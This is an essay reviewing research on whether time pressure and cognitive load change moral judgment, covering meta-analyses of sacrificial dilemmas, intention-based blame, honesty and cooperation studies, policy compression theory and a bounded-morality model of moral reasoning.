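Researchers could support opposite conclusions by citing different experiments. Meta-analyses reduce this problem by combining all the results that meet fixed criteria. A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. It covered cognitive load, time limits, instructions or tasks meant to change how much people reflect, and "ego depletion", which means tiring or stressing people with demanding tasks, lost sleep or hard exercise.

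The average effect was *g* = 0.06, where *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations and a positive number supports Greene's model. With an effect this tiny, a typical person in the more reflective group would be more utilitarian than about 52% of the other group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.12, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

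Limiting the analysis to the dilemmas that Greene considers the best test didn't produce stronger support for the model. The average effect was 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas and 0.05 in those that used only high-conflict personal ones, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Studies that combined several kinds of manipulation, which should have worked best, averaged −0.09. Support was stronger in studies that confirmed that their manipulation worked. Their average of 0.11 was statistically significant, but not significantly different from the average for the other studies.

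Missing studies could have inflated even these small numbers. If journals publish results regardless of what they show, the results of small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average. Here, small studies with results against Greene's model were almost entirely missing. One standard correction, which estimates the missing studies and adds them back, lowered the average from 0.06 to −0.02. Another lowered it to −0.11, but that method tends to correct too much, so the result is better read as no effect than as evidence of a reverse effect.

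An unpublished 2010 Harvard master's thesis by C. J. Houston reported four experiments with 686 people in total. Its title states that such tasks "do not interfere with utilitarian moral judgment". Across the whole meta-analysis, the peer-reviewed results averaged 0.08 and the unpublished ones −0.05, but only twelve results were unpublished.

A second meta-analysis, *Intuitive deontology?* (Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It combined 731 effects from 139 studies and found a small but statistically significant tendency for intuition to favour deontological judgments (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). If 50% of people gave the deontological answer when they reflected, this odds ratio would mean that about 54% gave it when they relied on intuition.

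The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. The 2024 estimate was a *g* of 0.06, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.12. The later analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.18, which a standard formula converts to a *g* of about 0.09, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.13. The two estimates are close, but the later one has a narrower interval that excludes zero.

The 2025 analysis is more precise because it draws on more data, with about twice as many studies and almost seven times as many effects as the 2024 analysis. The 2024 analysis had 109 effects and included only studies in English that asked adults what someone should do or whether an act was acceptable. It left out studies that asked people what they themselves would do.

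How much the missing studies matter remains in dispute. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues also searched for unpublished work and examined how robust their result was to bias. Searching helps, but it can't find experiments nobody wrote up. The first correction in the 2024 analysis lowered the estimate by 0.08, and a shift of that size would remove nearly all of the 2025 effect. But the larger set of studies may not have the same gap, so a small real effect remains plausible.

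A single experiment would need nearly 4,000 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small (0.09 standard deviations). Even the time experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, with 1,102 people, could reliably detect only effects about twice that size or larger. The small effect also means that time pressure and load, at least in the forms used in these experiments, change very few people's verdicts.

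### Quick utilitarian answers

Greene's model could be wrong about deliberation in a more basic way, because people may not need any effort to see the case for saving more lives. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, tested this on people who gave deontological answers. If these people never consider the number of lives, they should find it as easy to refuse to kill one person to save five as to refuse to kill five to save one. Earlier work had found that they were slower and less confident in the first case, so they apparently saw some merit in the other answer.

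They might have noticed the conflict by deliberating, then failed to override their first response. To test this, Białek and De Neys gave people a pattern of dots to remember while they judged both kinds of dilemma. In the first of three studies, 261 people rated their confidence in each answer on a seven-point scale. Half had to remember a difficult pattern of five dots on a four-by-four grid, a task that previous research had shown to tax working memory. If people needed working memory to notice the conflict, the drop in confidence should have shrunk under the heavier load. It didn't in any of the three studies, which suggests that people grasp both sides of the dilemma intuitively.

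Bence Bago and Wim De Neys traced how answers change as people think. In their 2019 experiments, people gave the first answer that came to mind and then answered again after more careful thought. In one experiment, 101 people gave the first answer under time pressure while also remembering a pattern of dots. Quinlan and Cohen report the pattern of answers:

- About 74% of the pairs were utilitarian both times.
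- About 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian.
- About 10% were deontological both times.

Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5% had been utilitarian from the start, so most people who chose to save more lives did not first have to overcome a deontological answer. About 5% of all answers changed from utilitarian to deontological after deliberation, but more changed the other way, and utilitarian answers rose from about 79% to about 85%. This small shift is in the direction Greene predicted and is compatible with the meta-analyses. The method may understate the effect of reflection, since people who have just given one answer may be reluctant to contradict themselves. The dilemmas also drew an unusually high share of utilitarian answers, so the proportions could be quite different in cases like the footbridge.

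Response times fit the idea that both answers can be intuitive. Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, describe an experiment in which people rated whether they would carry out a harmful act on a scale from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). In both personal and impersonal dilemmas, people gave ratings near either end quickly and ratings near the middle slowly. A slow answer therefore seems to be a sign that the person is torn, whichever way they decide.

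Greene could keep much of his model by accepting that some utilitarian answers are intuitive and claiming only that deliberation slightly favours them. This version is easier to defend than the original, but it no longer supports the idea that people under time pressure or mental load follow prohibitions because they can't calculate the consequences.

### When people think about reasons

Deliberation can also make people more responsive to moral rules. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 people. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers, while others had to rely on intuition.

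Everyone judged 48 dilemmas. Some involved rules against doing something, such as lying, and others involved rules that call for action, such as helping people in need. The costs and benefits of acting also varied. This let the researchers separately estimate how much people responded to consequences, how much they responded to moral norms, and whether they generally preferred to act or do nothing. The last estimate matters because someone who refuses to push the man may simply dislike getting involved.

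In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons responded more to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. They also responded more to consequences in the second experiment, but not in the first or third. This is the opposite of the pattern one would expect from Greene's model. More careful answering is unlikely to explain the result, since it should also have made people consistently more responsive to consequences. The extra time that some people took did not explain it either. In the third experiment, one group had to think about their intuitions before answering, which did not make them more responsive to norms.

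The researchers did not control which reasons people thought of. Rules may come to mind because they are easy to put into words. If so, the experiments show what happens when people prepare to justify themselves, rather than what reflection does in general. Even so, people who think harder don't always move towards counting lives.

### Why neither answer is the simpler one

Even if the effect of strain had been large, and hurried people had consistently refused to push the man, this would not show that strain had made their moral thinking simpler, because "save the most lives" is as short a rule as "don't kill". In a typical dilemma, people need only notice that the act would kill someone to apply "don't kill", or that five is more than one to apply "save the most lives". The experimenter has stated the outcomes in advance, which removes nearly all the computation that maximising welfare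 takes in real life.

The number of cues doesn't settle the matter either. Rejecting every killing takes one cue. But most people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, and that takes more cues than always saving the most lives. In five studies with 1,218 people, Bostyn et al. (2021) measured how strongly people distinguish between types of harm, for example by objecting more to harm used as a means than to harm as a side effect of helping. People who distinguished more strongly scored higher on both deontological and utilitarian tendencies. If strain made someone stop drawing these distinctions, it could push them towards either answer.

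A better test of simplicity is whether people under strain respond to fewer features of a case. The results from Tinghög and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. The utilitarian answer was more common in the switch case than in the footbridge case, by 41 percentage points among people under time pressure and 44 points among people who had to wait. The gap was 58 points for students under cognitive load and 61 for the control group. Strain barely changed the gap, even where it changed the answers to the individual cases.

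In the two lifeboat cases, too, students who were remembering seven-digit numbers evidently still noticed whether the victim had a chance of living. Under load, 73% approved of throwing the injured person overboard when the person would have died anyway, compared with 23% when the person could have survived. In the control group, the figures were 70% and 18%. The comparison isn't clean, because different students judged the two versions and the second group had a heavier load. The stories were also short, with unusually stark differences and little other detail, so strain could still make people miss subtler differences.

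## What drops out of moral judgment under strain

In sacrificial dilemmas, the stakes are explicit, usually a number of lives. Everyday moral judgments often depend on something less visible, such as whether the person who caused a harm meant to. Adults normally give intention a lot of weight, but they seem to give it less when they are doing a second task at the same time.

A consideration can seem to be missing from someone's judgment for several reasons. The person may not care about it, or they may care about it but not apply it to this case. They may apply it but leave it out when they explain themselves. They may also have failed to notice the relevant fact, in which case we can't infer whether they care about the consideration. Strain has changed their values only if they have stopped caring about it.

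### Accidents and failed attempts

In *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016) give the example of Mr Blue, who accidentally hits Mr Red while on a swing with his back to him. Most adults excuse Mr Blue. In *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations* (2013), Marine Buon and other colleagues tested whether people still excuse accidents when they are distracted. Participants watched animated cartoons in which a character hurt someone on purpose, hurt someone by accident, or played no part in the victim's injury. While watching, some also had to repeat speech aloud as they heard it, which is a demanding verbal task.

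Without the verbal task, people were lenient about accidents because they gave more weight to a character's harmless intention than to the harm the character had caused. While doing the task, they gave more weight to the harm and judged the same character harshly.

*The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent‐Based Moral Judgment* (2021) found the same shift and showed that adults under load judge much as young children do. Five-year-olds readily condemn someone who tries and fails to hurt another person, but children don't reliably excuse accidents until about seven to nine. In *The Dual Process model*, Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025) likewise found that load made adults judge accidents more harshly but didn't change how they judged failed attempts. Load also affected how wrong adults thought an act was, but not how much punishment they thought it deserved. Punishment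 judgments may have had less room to shift because adults already base them heavily on outcomes.

Buon and colleagues explain the difference between accidents and attempts by whether observers have to hold back a reaction to harm. Seeing Mr Red in pain makes people react negatively to whoever caused it. To excuse Mr Blue, they have to hold that reaction back while keeping his innocent intention in mind, and a second task makes this harder. A failed attempt hurts nobody, so it triggers no such reaction.

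People under load did not become more lenient toward failed attempts, which is also good evidence that they still care about intention. A bad intention is the only thing to condemn in a failed attempt, so people who had stopped caring about intention would have become more lenient.

### Did they notice that it was an accident?

Most of the evidence suggests that load does not make people mistake accidents for deliberate acts. In the 2013 experiment, load did not make intentions harder to detect than causes. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Mental states*, a review of when intentions matter to moral judgment, that people under load can still tell accidents from deliberate harm but judge the accidents more harshly. In both experiments in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) found that a memory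 task had no effect on people's tendency to see ambiguous actions as intentional.

Even when nothing is distracting them, people can also recognise an accident and still judge it by its result. In a story from *Means to an end* (Davenport and Coley, 2025), a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee, believing it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. In the first study, which included 157 students, about a third judged at least one accident or failed attempt by its outcome. Many of these people had correctly said what the person in the story intended. In a second study, none of the 134 participants mistook the accident they read about for a deliberate act.

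Load can affect how people read intentions when a case is less clear. People tend to call a side effect that someone foresees but isn't aiming for intentional if it is harmful and unintentional if it is helpful. Zucchelli and colleagues found that having to remember a pattern of dots made participants even less willing to call the helpful ones intentional. Kupfer and colleagues point out that most experiments use simple stories or cartoons, whereas real wrongdoing is often ambiguous. So outside the laboratory, a distracted person may fail to notice an innocent intention as well as fail to take it into account.

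Harsh judgments of accidents may also reflect a belief that the person was careless. An observer who blames Mr Blue might think he should have looked behind him. Young children judge accidents more harshly when someone was careless. Adults between about 60 and 90 condemn accidents more than younger adults do, and they also infer more negligence. If load has the same effect, people under load still judge Mr Blue's state of mind, but they ask whether he took care instead of what he meant to do. To test this, researchers would have to measure how careless people think he was, with and without load.

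### Lying, giving and cooperating

Behavioural studies can show whether strain weakens people's concern for others when acting on that concern costs money. In a typical lying experiment, participants can earn more by misreporting a result that nobody else has seen. The lie may take money from an abstract victim, such as a research budget, or a concrete one, such as another participant.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), a meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues, combined 73 effects on the share of people who lied, from 12,711 participants. When the victim was abstract, pushing people to rely on intuition increased the share of liars (log odds ratio = 0.38), an effect that would raise a share of 50% to about 59%. They also told bigger lies (*g* = 0.26). When the lie harmed a concrete person, intuition had no significant effect.

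The researchers suggest that people intuitively want both to get the money and to avoid harming others, and that these impulses cancel out when the victim is concrete. If so, people under strain still care about others, but they have to see whom they would hurt. A research budget also belongs to someone, but people have to think for a moment to see who loses. This explanation is tentative because the studies were unevenly divided between abstract and concrete victims and their results varied widely.

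The average effect on giving is even smaller. *Altruism, fast and slow* covers 22 experiments with more than 12,000 people and finds that promoting intuition had almost no overall effect. Either strain makes no difference to generosity, or it makes some people more generous and others less.

Researchers have argued more about cooperation. David Rand and colleagues proposed that people cooperate by habit, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and that reflection lets them see when they can get away with selfishness. A 2020 meta-analysis by other researchers pooled 82 results from games that people played only once. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.2 percentage points, but this depended on six experiments that told people to follow emotion over reason, which raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six, the average increase was 1 point and not statistically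 significant.

Telling people to follow their emotions may hint that generosity is the right response. It also doesn't reduce their time or memory, so these six experiments provide little evidence about the effects of such limits. The 1-point average is comparable to the tiny effects that Rehren (2024) found for sacrificial dilemmas in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*. A single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

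In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2023) looked for a pattern across cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and judgments about duties. His meta-analysis suggests that intuition favours rules related to self-preservation. People avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they could get hurt themselves) and dislike having less than others. On this account, a person under strain still responds to several considerations, but only those closest to their own safety and standing remain strong.

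Studies of reciprocity offer mixed support for his conclusion about having less than others. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Some experiments found that people refused unfair offers more often under strain, while others found no change or fewer refusals.

### Less selective punishment

A player who refuses an offer in the Ultimatum Game may be punishing the other player or just declining to cooperate. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, separated the two. Their 206 participants played 20 rounds, each with a different partner. Each player could put 30 cents into a pot, which grew by a third and was split equally. If both paid in, each gained 10 cents. If only one did, that player lost 10 cents and the other gained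 20. Participants could then pay a few cents to take ten times as much from their partner. About half the participants had to classify musical tones while they played.

The researchers used a model that separates punishment aimed at cheats from punishment that ignores what the partner did. Let *M* be the probability that a person who paid in punishes a partner specifically for cheating, and *b* the probability that they punish regardless. Then:

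P(punish a cheat) = *M* + (1 − *M*) × *b*

P(punish a partner who paid in) = *b*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *M* × (1 − *b*), which measures how much the partner's behaviour affects punishment. Suppose *M* is 0.50 and *b* is 0.05. The person punishes 52.5% of cheats and 5% of cooperative partners. If load lowers *M* to 0.45 and raises *b* to 0.10, the person punishes 50.5% of cheats and 10% of cooperative partners. The share of cheats punished barely changes, but the gap between the two punishment rates shrinks from 47.5 to 40.5 percentage points.

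Load lowered *M* and raised *b* in the experiment, but both effects were very small (*w* = 0.05, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small). People under load also cooperated less. We can infer little about their morals from this, because their partners were computer programs that always punished cheating, so cooperation was also the profitable choice.

When Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) gave people five seconds to decide in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, *M* again fell (*w* = 0.06) and *b* rose (*w* = 0.09). Participants seem to have dropped a consideration, since what the partner did made less difference. But people who press keys at random produce the same pattern, so time pressure may only have made participants careless.

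In a second experiment, 508 people either decided at once whether to punish or had to think for 30 seconds first. The pause raised *M* but left *b* unchanged. This is harder to explain by carelessness, because greater care should have lowered *b* as well. In a third experiment, with 527 people, those who spent the pause thinking about whether punishment would be profitable punished cheats less than those who thought about whether the partner had been fair. Extra time therefore gives more weight to whichever consideration a person spends it on.

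### Fewer reasons for the same verdict

Load changed people's judgments in the studies of accidents, but it can also change how people defend a judgment without changing the judgment itself. *Moral dumbfounding* means defending a moral judgment without having reasons to support it, as many people did when Jonathan Haidt asked them about consensual incest. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a preregistered study (the researchers fixed its plan in advance) of 1,686 people. Those under load gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but load did not change their judgments.

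People under load may have weighed the same considerations but been too busy to put them into words. Or the judgment might have come from a quick reaction, with people who had spare attention inventing reasons for it afterwards. Or load might have removed some considerations while the rest were enough to produce the same verdict. All three explanations fit an unchanged verdict, so to tell them apart researchers would need to vary the features of the case and see whether the judgment still changes in response, as the experiments on accidents did. The study shows that a short list of reasons is poor evidence of simple values, particularly when the person was busy.

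### Integrative complexity

The same problem affects research on *integrative complexity*, which is how many perspectives a person distinguishes and how well they connect them. Researchers score speeches, letters or interviews on a scale from 1 to 7. A text that presents only one side of an issue scores 1. A text that presents several perspectives as reasonable scores 3 if it doesn't connect them, and higher if it explains how they interact or the trade-offs between them.

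In 1977 the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored the complexity of messages that government leaders wrote during international crises. Complexity was lower in crises that ended in war. It fell as the crisis of 1914 approached its climax, but rose during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders were under enormous stress both times, so stress doesn't always simplify what people write. The falling scores of 1914 could mean that leaders under pressure saw fewer sides of the problem, or that they saw several and wrote bluntly to appear resolute.

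Tetlock later argued that complexity depends largely on conflict between a person's values. Under his 1986 *value pluralism model*, people think about an issue in more complex ways when it brings into conflict two values they hold strongly and about equally. Deciding whether the state may read private letters is easy for someone who cares a great deal about privacy and little about national security, but someone who cares a great deal about both has to work out when one should give way. Tetlock asked people to rank their values and then write about policy issues, and their answers were more complex when the competing values ranked high and close together.

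Tetlock's earlier analysis of interviews with British members of parliament fits the model. Moderate socialists gave the most complex answers, and politicians at either extreme gave the least complex. Tetlock argued that moderate socialists did so because they valued both freedom and equality highly and often had to choose between them. These results are correlations, so people who like complicated thinking might also be the ones who rank several values highly.

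If the model is right, a person can have many values and still sound simple about an issue that involves only one of them. So a low score on one topic doesn't show that someone's values are simple, even if they had plenty of time to think.

### When the strain ends

The two-answer method that Bago and De Neys used for sacrificial dilemmas could show whether people apply a neglected value again once the strain is gone. People could judge Mr Blue while repeating speech aloud, then again in silence. If load had only kept them from applying their concern for intention, most who blamed him the first time should excuse him the second. The load experiments on accidents compared judgments made with and without the second task, so they show the effect of load but not whether it lasts.

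Some indirect evidence suggests that people need time to apply what they know. Before their first study, Davenport and Coley had some participants read a short text about when it is and isn't appropriate to explain things by their purpose. The text unexpectedly made people less prone to see purposes everywhere. It also made people who had to wait ten seconds before answering less likely to judge by outcomes, but had no detectable effect on such judgments when people had to answer within two seconds. The groups were small, at 85 and 72 people, so the contrast is only suggestive.

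Other limits last for years. People who score higher on reasoning tests, or who think more deliberately, are more forgiving of accidents. Autistic people, who often find it harder to infer what others are thinking, more often judge that accidents deserve the same punishment as deliberate harm. One might expect such a lasting difficulty to make people care less about intention.

Kupfer and colleagues report evidence against that. When researchers make an intention very obvious, autistic people can judge much as other people do, and young children take it into account too. So their usual judgments understate how much they care about intention. This is the strongest sign that people can still care about a consideration despite a long-lasting limit, although it applies only to people who already know that intentions matter.

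## How a limit on capacity removes distinctions

People who were repeating speech aloud could still tell Mr Blue's accident from a deliberate blow, but they judged the two more alike. The theory of policy compression explains mathematically why limited minds treat different cases alike and predicts which distinctions they give up first. Cognitive scientists developed it for choices in general and have tested it with pictures and keyboards rather than moral problems.

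Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) give the example of a doctor in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*. Patients do best when the doctor tailors treatment to each of them, but this means taking in details about every patient and remembering which treatment suits whom. Doctors often save effort by prescribing something that works reasonably well for most people. A doctor who does this may still care about the patients it suits badly.

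### The price of telling cases apart

A policy, in this theory, gives the probability of each act in each situation. Policy complexity measures how much a person's acts depend on the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, define it as the sum, over all situations *s* and acts *a*, of:

*P*(*s*) × π(*a*|*s*) × log₂[π(*a*|*s*) ÷ *P*(*a*)]

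Here *P*(*s*) is how often the situation occurs, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of the act in that situation, and *P*(*a*) is how often the person performs the act overall. The total, written *I*(*S*;*A*), is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a person does the same thing in every situation, π(*a*|*s*) equals *P*(*a*), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. The total is highest when every situation has its own act.

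Policy complexity differs from description length and computing time. Someone who agonises for an hour over every question but always tells the truth has a policy complexity of zero.

A person with limited capacity faces a trade-off, because responding to the situation earns more reward but uses more information. We can describe this as maximising average reward minus a price for each bit. The best policy then has the form:

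π(*a*|*s*) ∝ *P*(*a*) × exp(β*Q*(*s*,*a*))

*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the reward for the act in that situation, and β is about 0.69 divided by the reward subtracted for each bit of information used. The symbol ∝ means that we scale the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the subtraction per bit is small, β is large and the person mostly chooses whichever act has the highest reward in the situation. When it is large, β is close to zero, the exponential is close to 1 for every act, and the person does what they usually do.

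### Losing the exceptions to honesty

Suppose that telling the truth is right in 90% of cases and lying is right in the other 10%. The right act earns 1 and the wrong act earns 0. "Always tell the truth" uses 0 bits and earns 0.9 on average. Telling every case apart earns 1.0 and uses:

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

So 0.47 bits of information add 0.1 to the average reward.

The formula for the best policy shows how the exception can disappear. Take someone who lies 10% of the time overall, with β equal to 1. In an exceptional case, the weight on lying is 0.1 × *e*, or about 0.27, and the weight on the truth is 0.9. They therefore lie in only 23% of exceptional cases and 4% of ordinary ones, which makes their overall rate of lying 5.9%. The formula depends on this overall rate, so putting in the new figure lowers it again, to 3.5%, and further rounds bring it down to zero.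 With β at 1, the best policy is to tell the truth in every case, including the exceptional ones.

When information is easier to process, part of the exception remains. Someone who can process half of the 0.47 bits does best by lying in about 64% of exceptional cases and 0.3% of ordinary ones, which earns 0.96 on average.

The stakes also matter. If the right act in an exceptional case earns 5, always telling the truth still earns 0.9, but distinguishing every case earns 1.4, so the same 0.47 bits now add 0.5. The table includes an exception that comes up in only 1% of cases. Its last column gives the penalty on information above which the best policy ignores the exception completely.

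| Exception | Bits needed to tell every case apart | Gain in average reward | Price per bit above which the exception disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases, stakes of 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 10% of cases, stakes of 1 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1% of cases, stakes of 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 10% of cases, stakes of 5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 3.75 |

As the penalty on using information rises, rare exceptions with low stakes disappear first. The rarer an exception is, the less information it takes to detect, but the gain from detecting it shrinks even faster. High stakes can make up for rarity, so the 1% exception with stakes of 5 outlasts the 10% exception with stakes of 1.

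The rule that remains is the one with the highest average reward, which need not be the one that is right most often. If the stakes were 10 in the 10% of cases that are exceptional, always lying would earn 1.0 on average and always telling the truth would earn 0.9. Someone who could use no information about the case would do better to lie every time.

### Experiments with pictures and keys

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, a single key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key that earned the same reward. People preferred the shared key for both of those pictures, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Someone who learned the correct keys for each picture separately would have no reason to prefer it.

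Another task tested time pressure. One key was best for two of the three pictures, and a different key was best for the third. When people had one second to answer instead of two, their policy complexity fell by 0.5 standard deviations, and they earned less. For the third picture, they also more often pressed the key that was best for the other two. They did not press the second-best key more often for those two pictures.

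Carelessness alone can't easily explain this pattern, because careless people should make more mistakes with every picture. The pattern is therefore better evidence that people fall back on a default than the experiments on punishing cheats are, because random key presses could have produced the effects of time pressure in those experiments.

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave people an explicit default. Each of six pictures had its own correct key, which earned 1 point, while pressing another picture's key lost 0.18 points. A seventh, "safe" key always earned 0.2 points. Pressing any one of the other keys every time would earn less than 0.02 points on average, so the safe key was by far the best choice for someone who ignored the pictures. As the time limit fell from 2 seconds to 1 and then to 0.5, people used the safe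 key more and their policy complexity fell.

However, 13 of the 75 people in the analysis earned much less than they would have by always pressing the safe key. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people had a poor idea of what each key paid. Liu and Gershman left 26 other people out of the analysis because they had missed too many deadlines, so the results probably omit many of the people most affected by time pressure.

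Liu and colleagues tested the effect of stakes by changing the pay for pressing the correct key. It was usually 2.5 cents in one block of trials and 0.025 cents in another, barely more than the 0.024 cents for a wrong key. As the theory predicts, people distinguished more between pictures when the stakes were higher.

But people still distinguished between pictures when almost nothing was at stake. Doing well in that block earned them less than one cent more than doing badly, so anyone who cared only about money should have ignored the pictures. To fit this behaviour, Liu and colleagues had to assume that people found it rewarding to be right. They treated a correct answer in the low-stakes block as worth 75% as much as one in the high-stakes block, a figure they acknowledge was ad hoc.

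Across their four experiments, effort also seemed to rise faster than complexity. If so, each further distinction takes more effort than the last, and people may stop adding distinctions well before they reach the limit of their capacity.

A simulation shows that distinctions can survive where mistakes carry large penalties. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to cross a grid beside a cliff, where it lost 1 point for each step and 100 for falling. As they increased the penalty for using information, the program's choices depended less on its position in most of the grid, but still depended strongly on it along the narrow safe path above the cliff.

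Wu and Sims then moved the hazards. Programs that were penalized more for using information saw their scores fall less at first, because they had relied less on the details of the old layout, but they scored lower once they had adapted. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but not that people behave this way.

The theory also has gaps. Most of Lai and Gershman's participants earned less than the best possible reward for their level of complexity, and the bias toward common keys doesn't fully explain the shortfall. The theory also assumes that people prefer simpler policies when nothing else is at stake, but there is evidence that they sometimes seek complexity, for instance in games with no explicit reward.

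### Breadth and depth

Policy compression counts the capacity needed to respond to the situation, but not the work of predicting what an act would lead to. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) propose a theoretical model of moral reasoning that includes this work. They ran no experiments to test it.

In their model, a person has to decide how many parties to consider and how far ahead to look. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups that the person tells apart, plus the number of links through which they affect one another. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that the person traces the consequences. The total cost can't exceed a budget *B*:

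α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*

The first term is the effort of keeping everyone in mind, and the second is the effort of tracing what happens to them. The weights are α and β, and this β is unrelated to the β in policy compression. The exponent *p* sets how quickly the effort grows with depth.

Suppose α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 100, so the limit is *b* × (1 + *H*) ≤ 100. A breadth of 10 allows a depth of 9, while a breadth of 20 allows a depth of only 4. If *p* is 2 instead, the depths fall to 3 and 2.

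Links count towards breadth, so adding a few people can use much more of the budget. Four people who all affect one another have six links between them, for a breadth of 10. Six such people have 15 links, for a breadth of 21, and the depth that the budget allows falls from 9 to 3 (with *p* equal to 1). A person who starts to consider two more people may therefore have to stop thinking about most of the later consequences.

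Kanwal and colleagues chose this formula because it is easy to work with. In the worst case, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with depth, so looking ahead would be much more demanding than the formula implies. The general conclusion that breadth and depth compete is more secure than the specific numbers.

### A moderator with five users

The worked example is about moderating an online community with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two pairs. Polarisation spreads from the extremists to the moderates through the connector. The moderator can sanction people once, at the start. A sanction makes a person less polarised immediately but also causes resentment, which spreads and fades slowly. The aim is to keep both polarisation and disagreement low over time. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

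| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops the spread. One who looks ten steps ahead foresees resentment travelling through all the connector's links, and sanctions only the extremists. Both moderators have the same aim, but the short-sighted choice does about 0.32 worse in the long run.

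Too little breadth can cause the same loss. In the model, a moderator who puts the two extremists and the connector in one category must treat all three the same. The moderator then cannot sanction only the extremists, no matter how far ahead the moderator looks. But a moderator with separate categories for extremists, connector and moderates can still find the best option, because treating the two extremists alike loses nothing. As with the exceptions to honesty, which distinctions a person drops matters more than how many.

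Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers that determine sanctions and resentment, so the example shows only that such reversals can happen, not how often they happen in real communities.

### Virtue without planning

Kanwal and colleagues describe several ethical theories as ways of using limited capacity. In their scheme, utilitarians consider as many people as they can but don't look very far ahead. Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, consider a few people in depth. Deontologists save effort by ruling out certain acts before comparing the rest.

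Virtue has a depth of zero in this scheme. A virtuous person has learned from experience how to respond, so they don't need to trace any consequences at the moment of decision. They did the work earlier, while learning, like Mill's sailors with their tables. This makes virtue suitable for decisions that leave no time to think. Kanwal and colleagues add that such a policy is sensitive to context, so a response that a person learned in one setting may serve them badly in another. (Experts' learned responses are the obvious comparison.)

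Kanwal and colleagues call these sketches caricatures and concede that people can also disagree about welfare itself. I think they should concede more, because some of the theories in their scheme would disagree even with an unlimited budget. Their utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, while their contractualist looks at whoever does worst. Suppose one act gives two people 10 and 0 units of welfare, and another gives them 4 each. The utilitarian prefers the first act and the contractualist prefers the second, and more calculation wouldn't change either preference. Ross's refusal to break a promise for a tiny gain is similar, since he had already stipulated all the consequences.

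Some of their psychological evidence is also weak. They say that cognitive load and time pressure impair deeper moral reasoning, citing small early experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, but later meta-analyses found only tiny effects. The research they cite on accidents is better support.

### What happens to the values

Both models assume that what a person cares about stays fixed. In policy compression, changing how heavily information is penalised changes β but leaves every reward *Q*(*s*,*a*) unchanged. The person who always tells the truth still loses 1 or 5 each time a lie would have been right. In Bounded Morality, all the moderators have the same measure of welfare. So the models show how limits can simplify behaviour without simplifying values, but they can't be evidence that limits simplify values too.

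They do suggest a way to tell the two apart. Suppose Carla thinks a lie is right in 10% of cases, with stakes of 1, while Dev thinks lying is never right. If processing each bit of information lowers their payoff by more than 0.32, both always tell the truth. If that amount falls below 0.32, perhaps because they have more time, Carla will begin to make exceptions and Dev won't. Raising the stakes of the exceptional cases should also lead Carla to make exceptions.

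A harder problem is that β and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product. Someone with a β of 1 and stakes of 1 in every case behaves exactly like someone with a β of 0.2 and stakes of 5 in every case. So if a person ignores a moral distinction, we can't tell from that behaviour alone whether they find it too hard to draw or don't care enough to try. Lai and Gershman's participants who had complex policies in one task tended to have them in the others (correlations of 0.43 to 0.57), which could likewise reflect either their capacity or how hard they chose to try.

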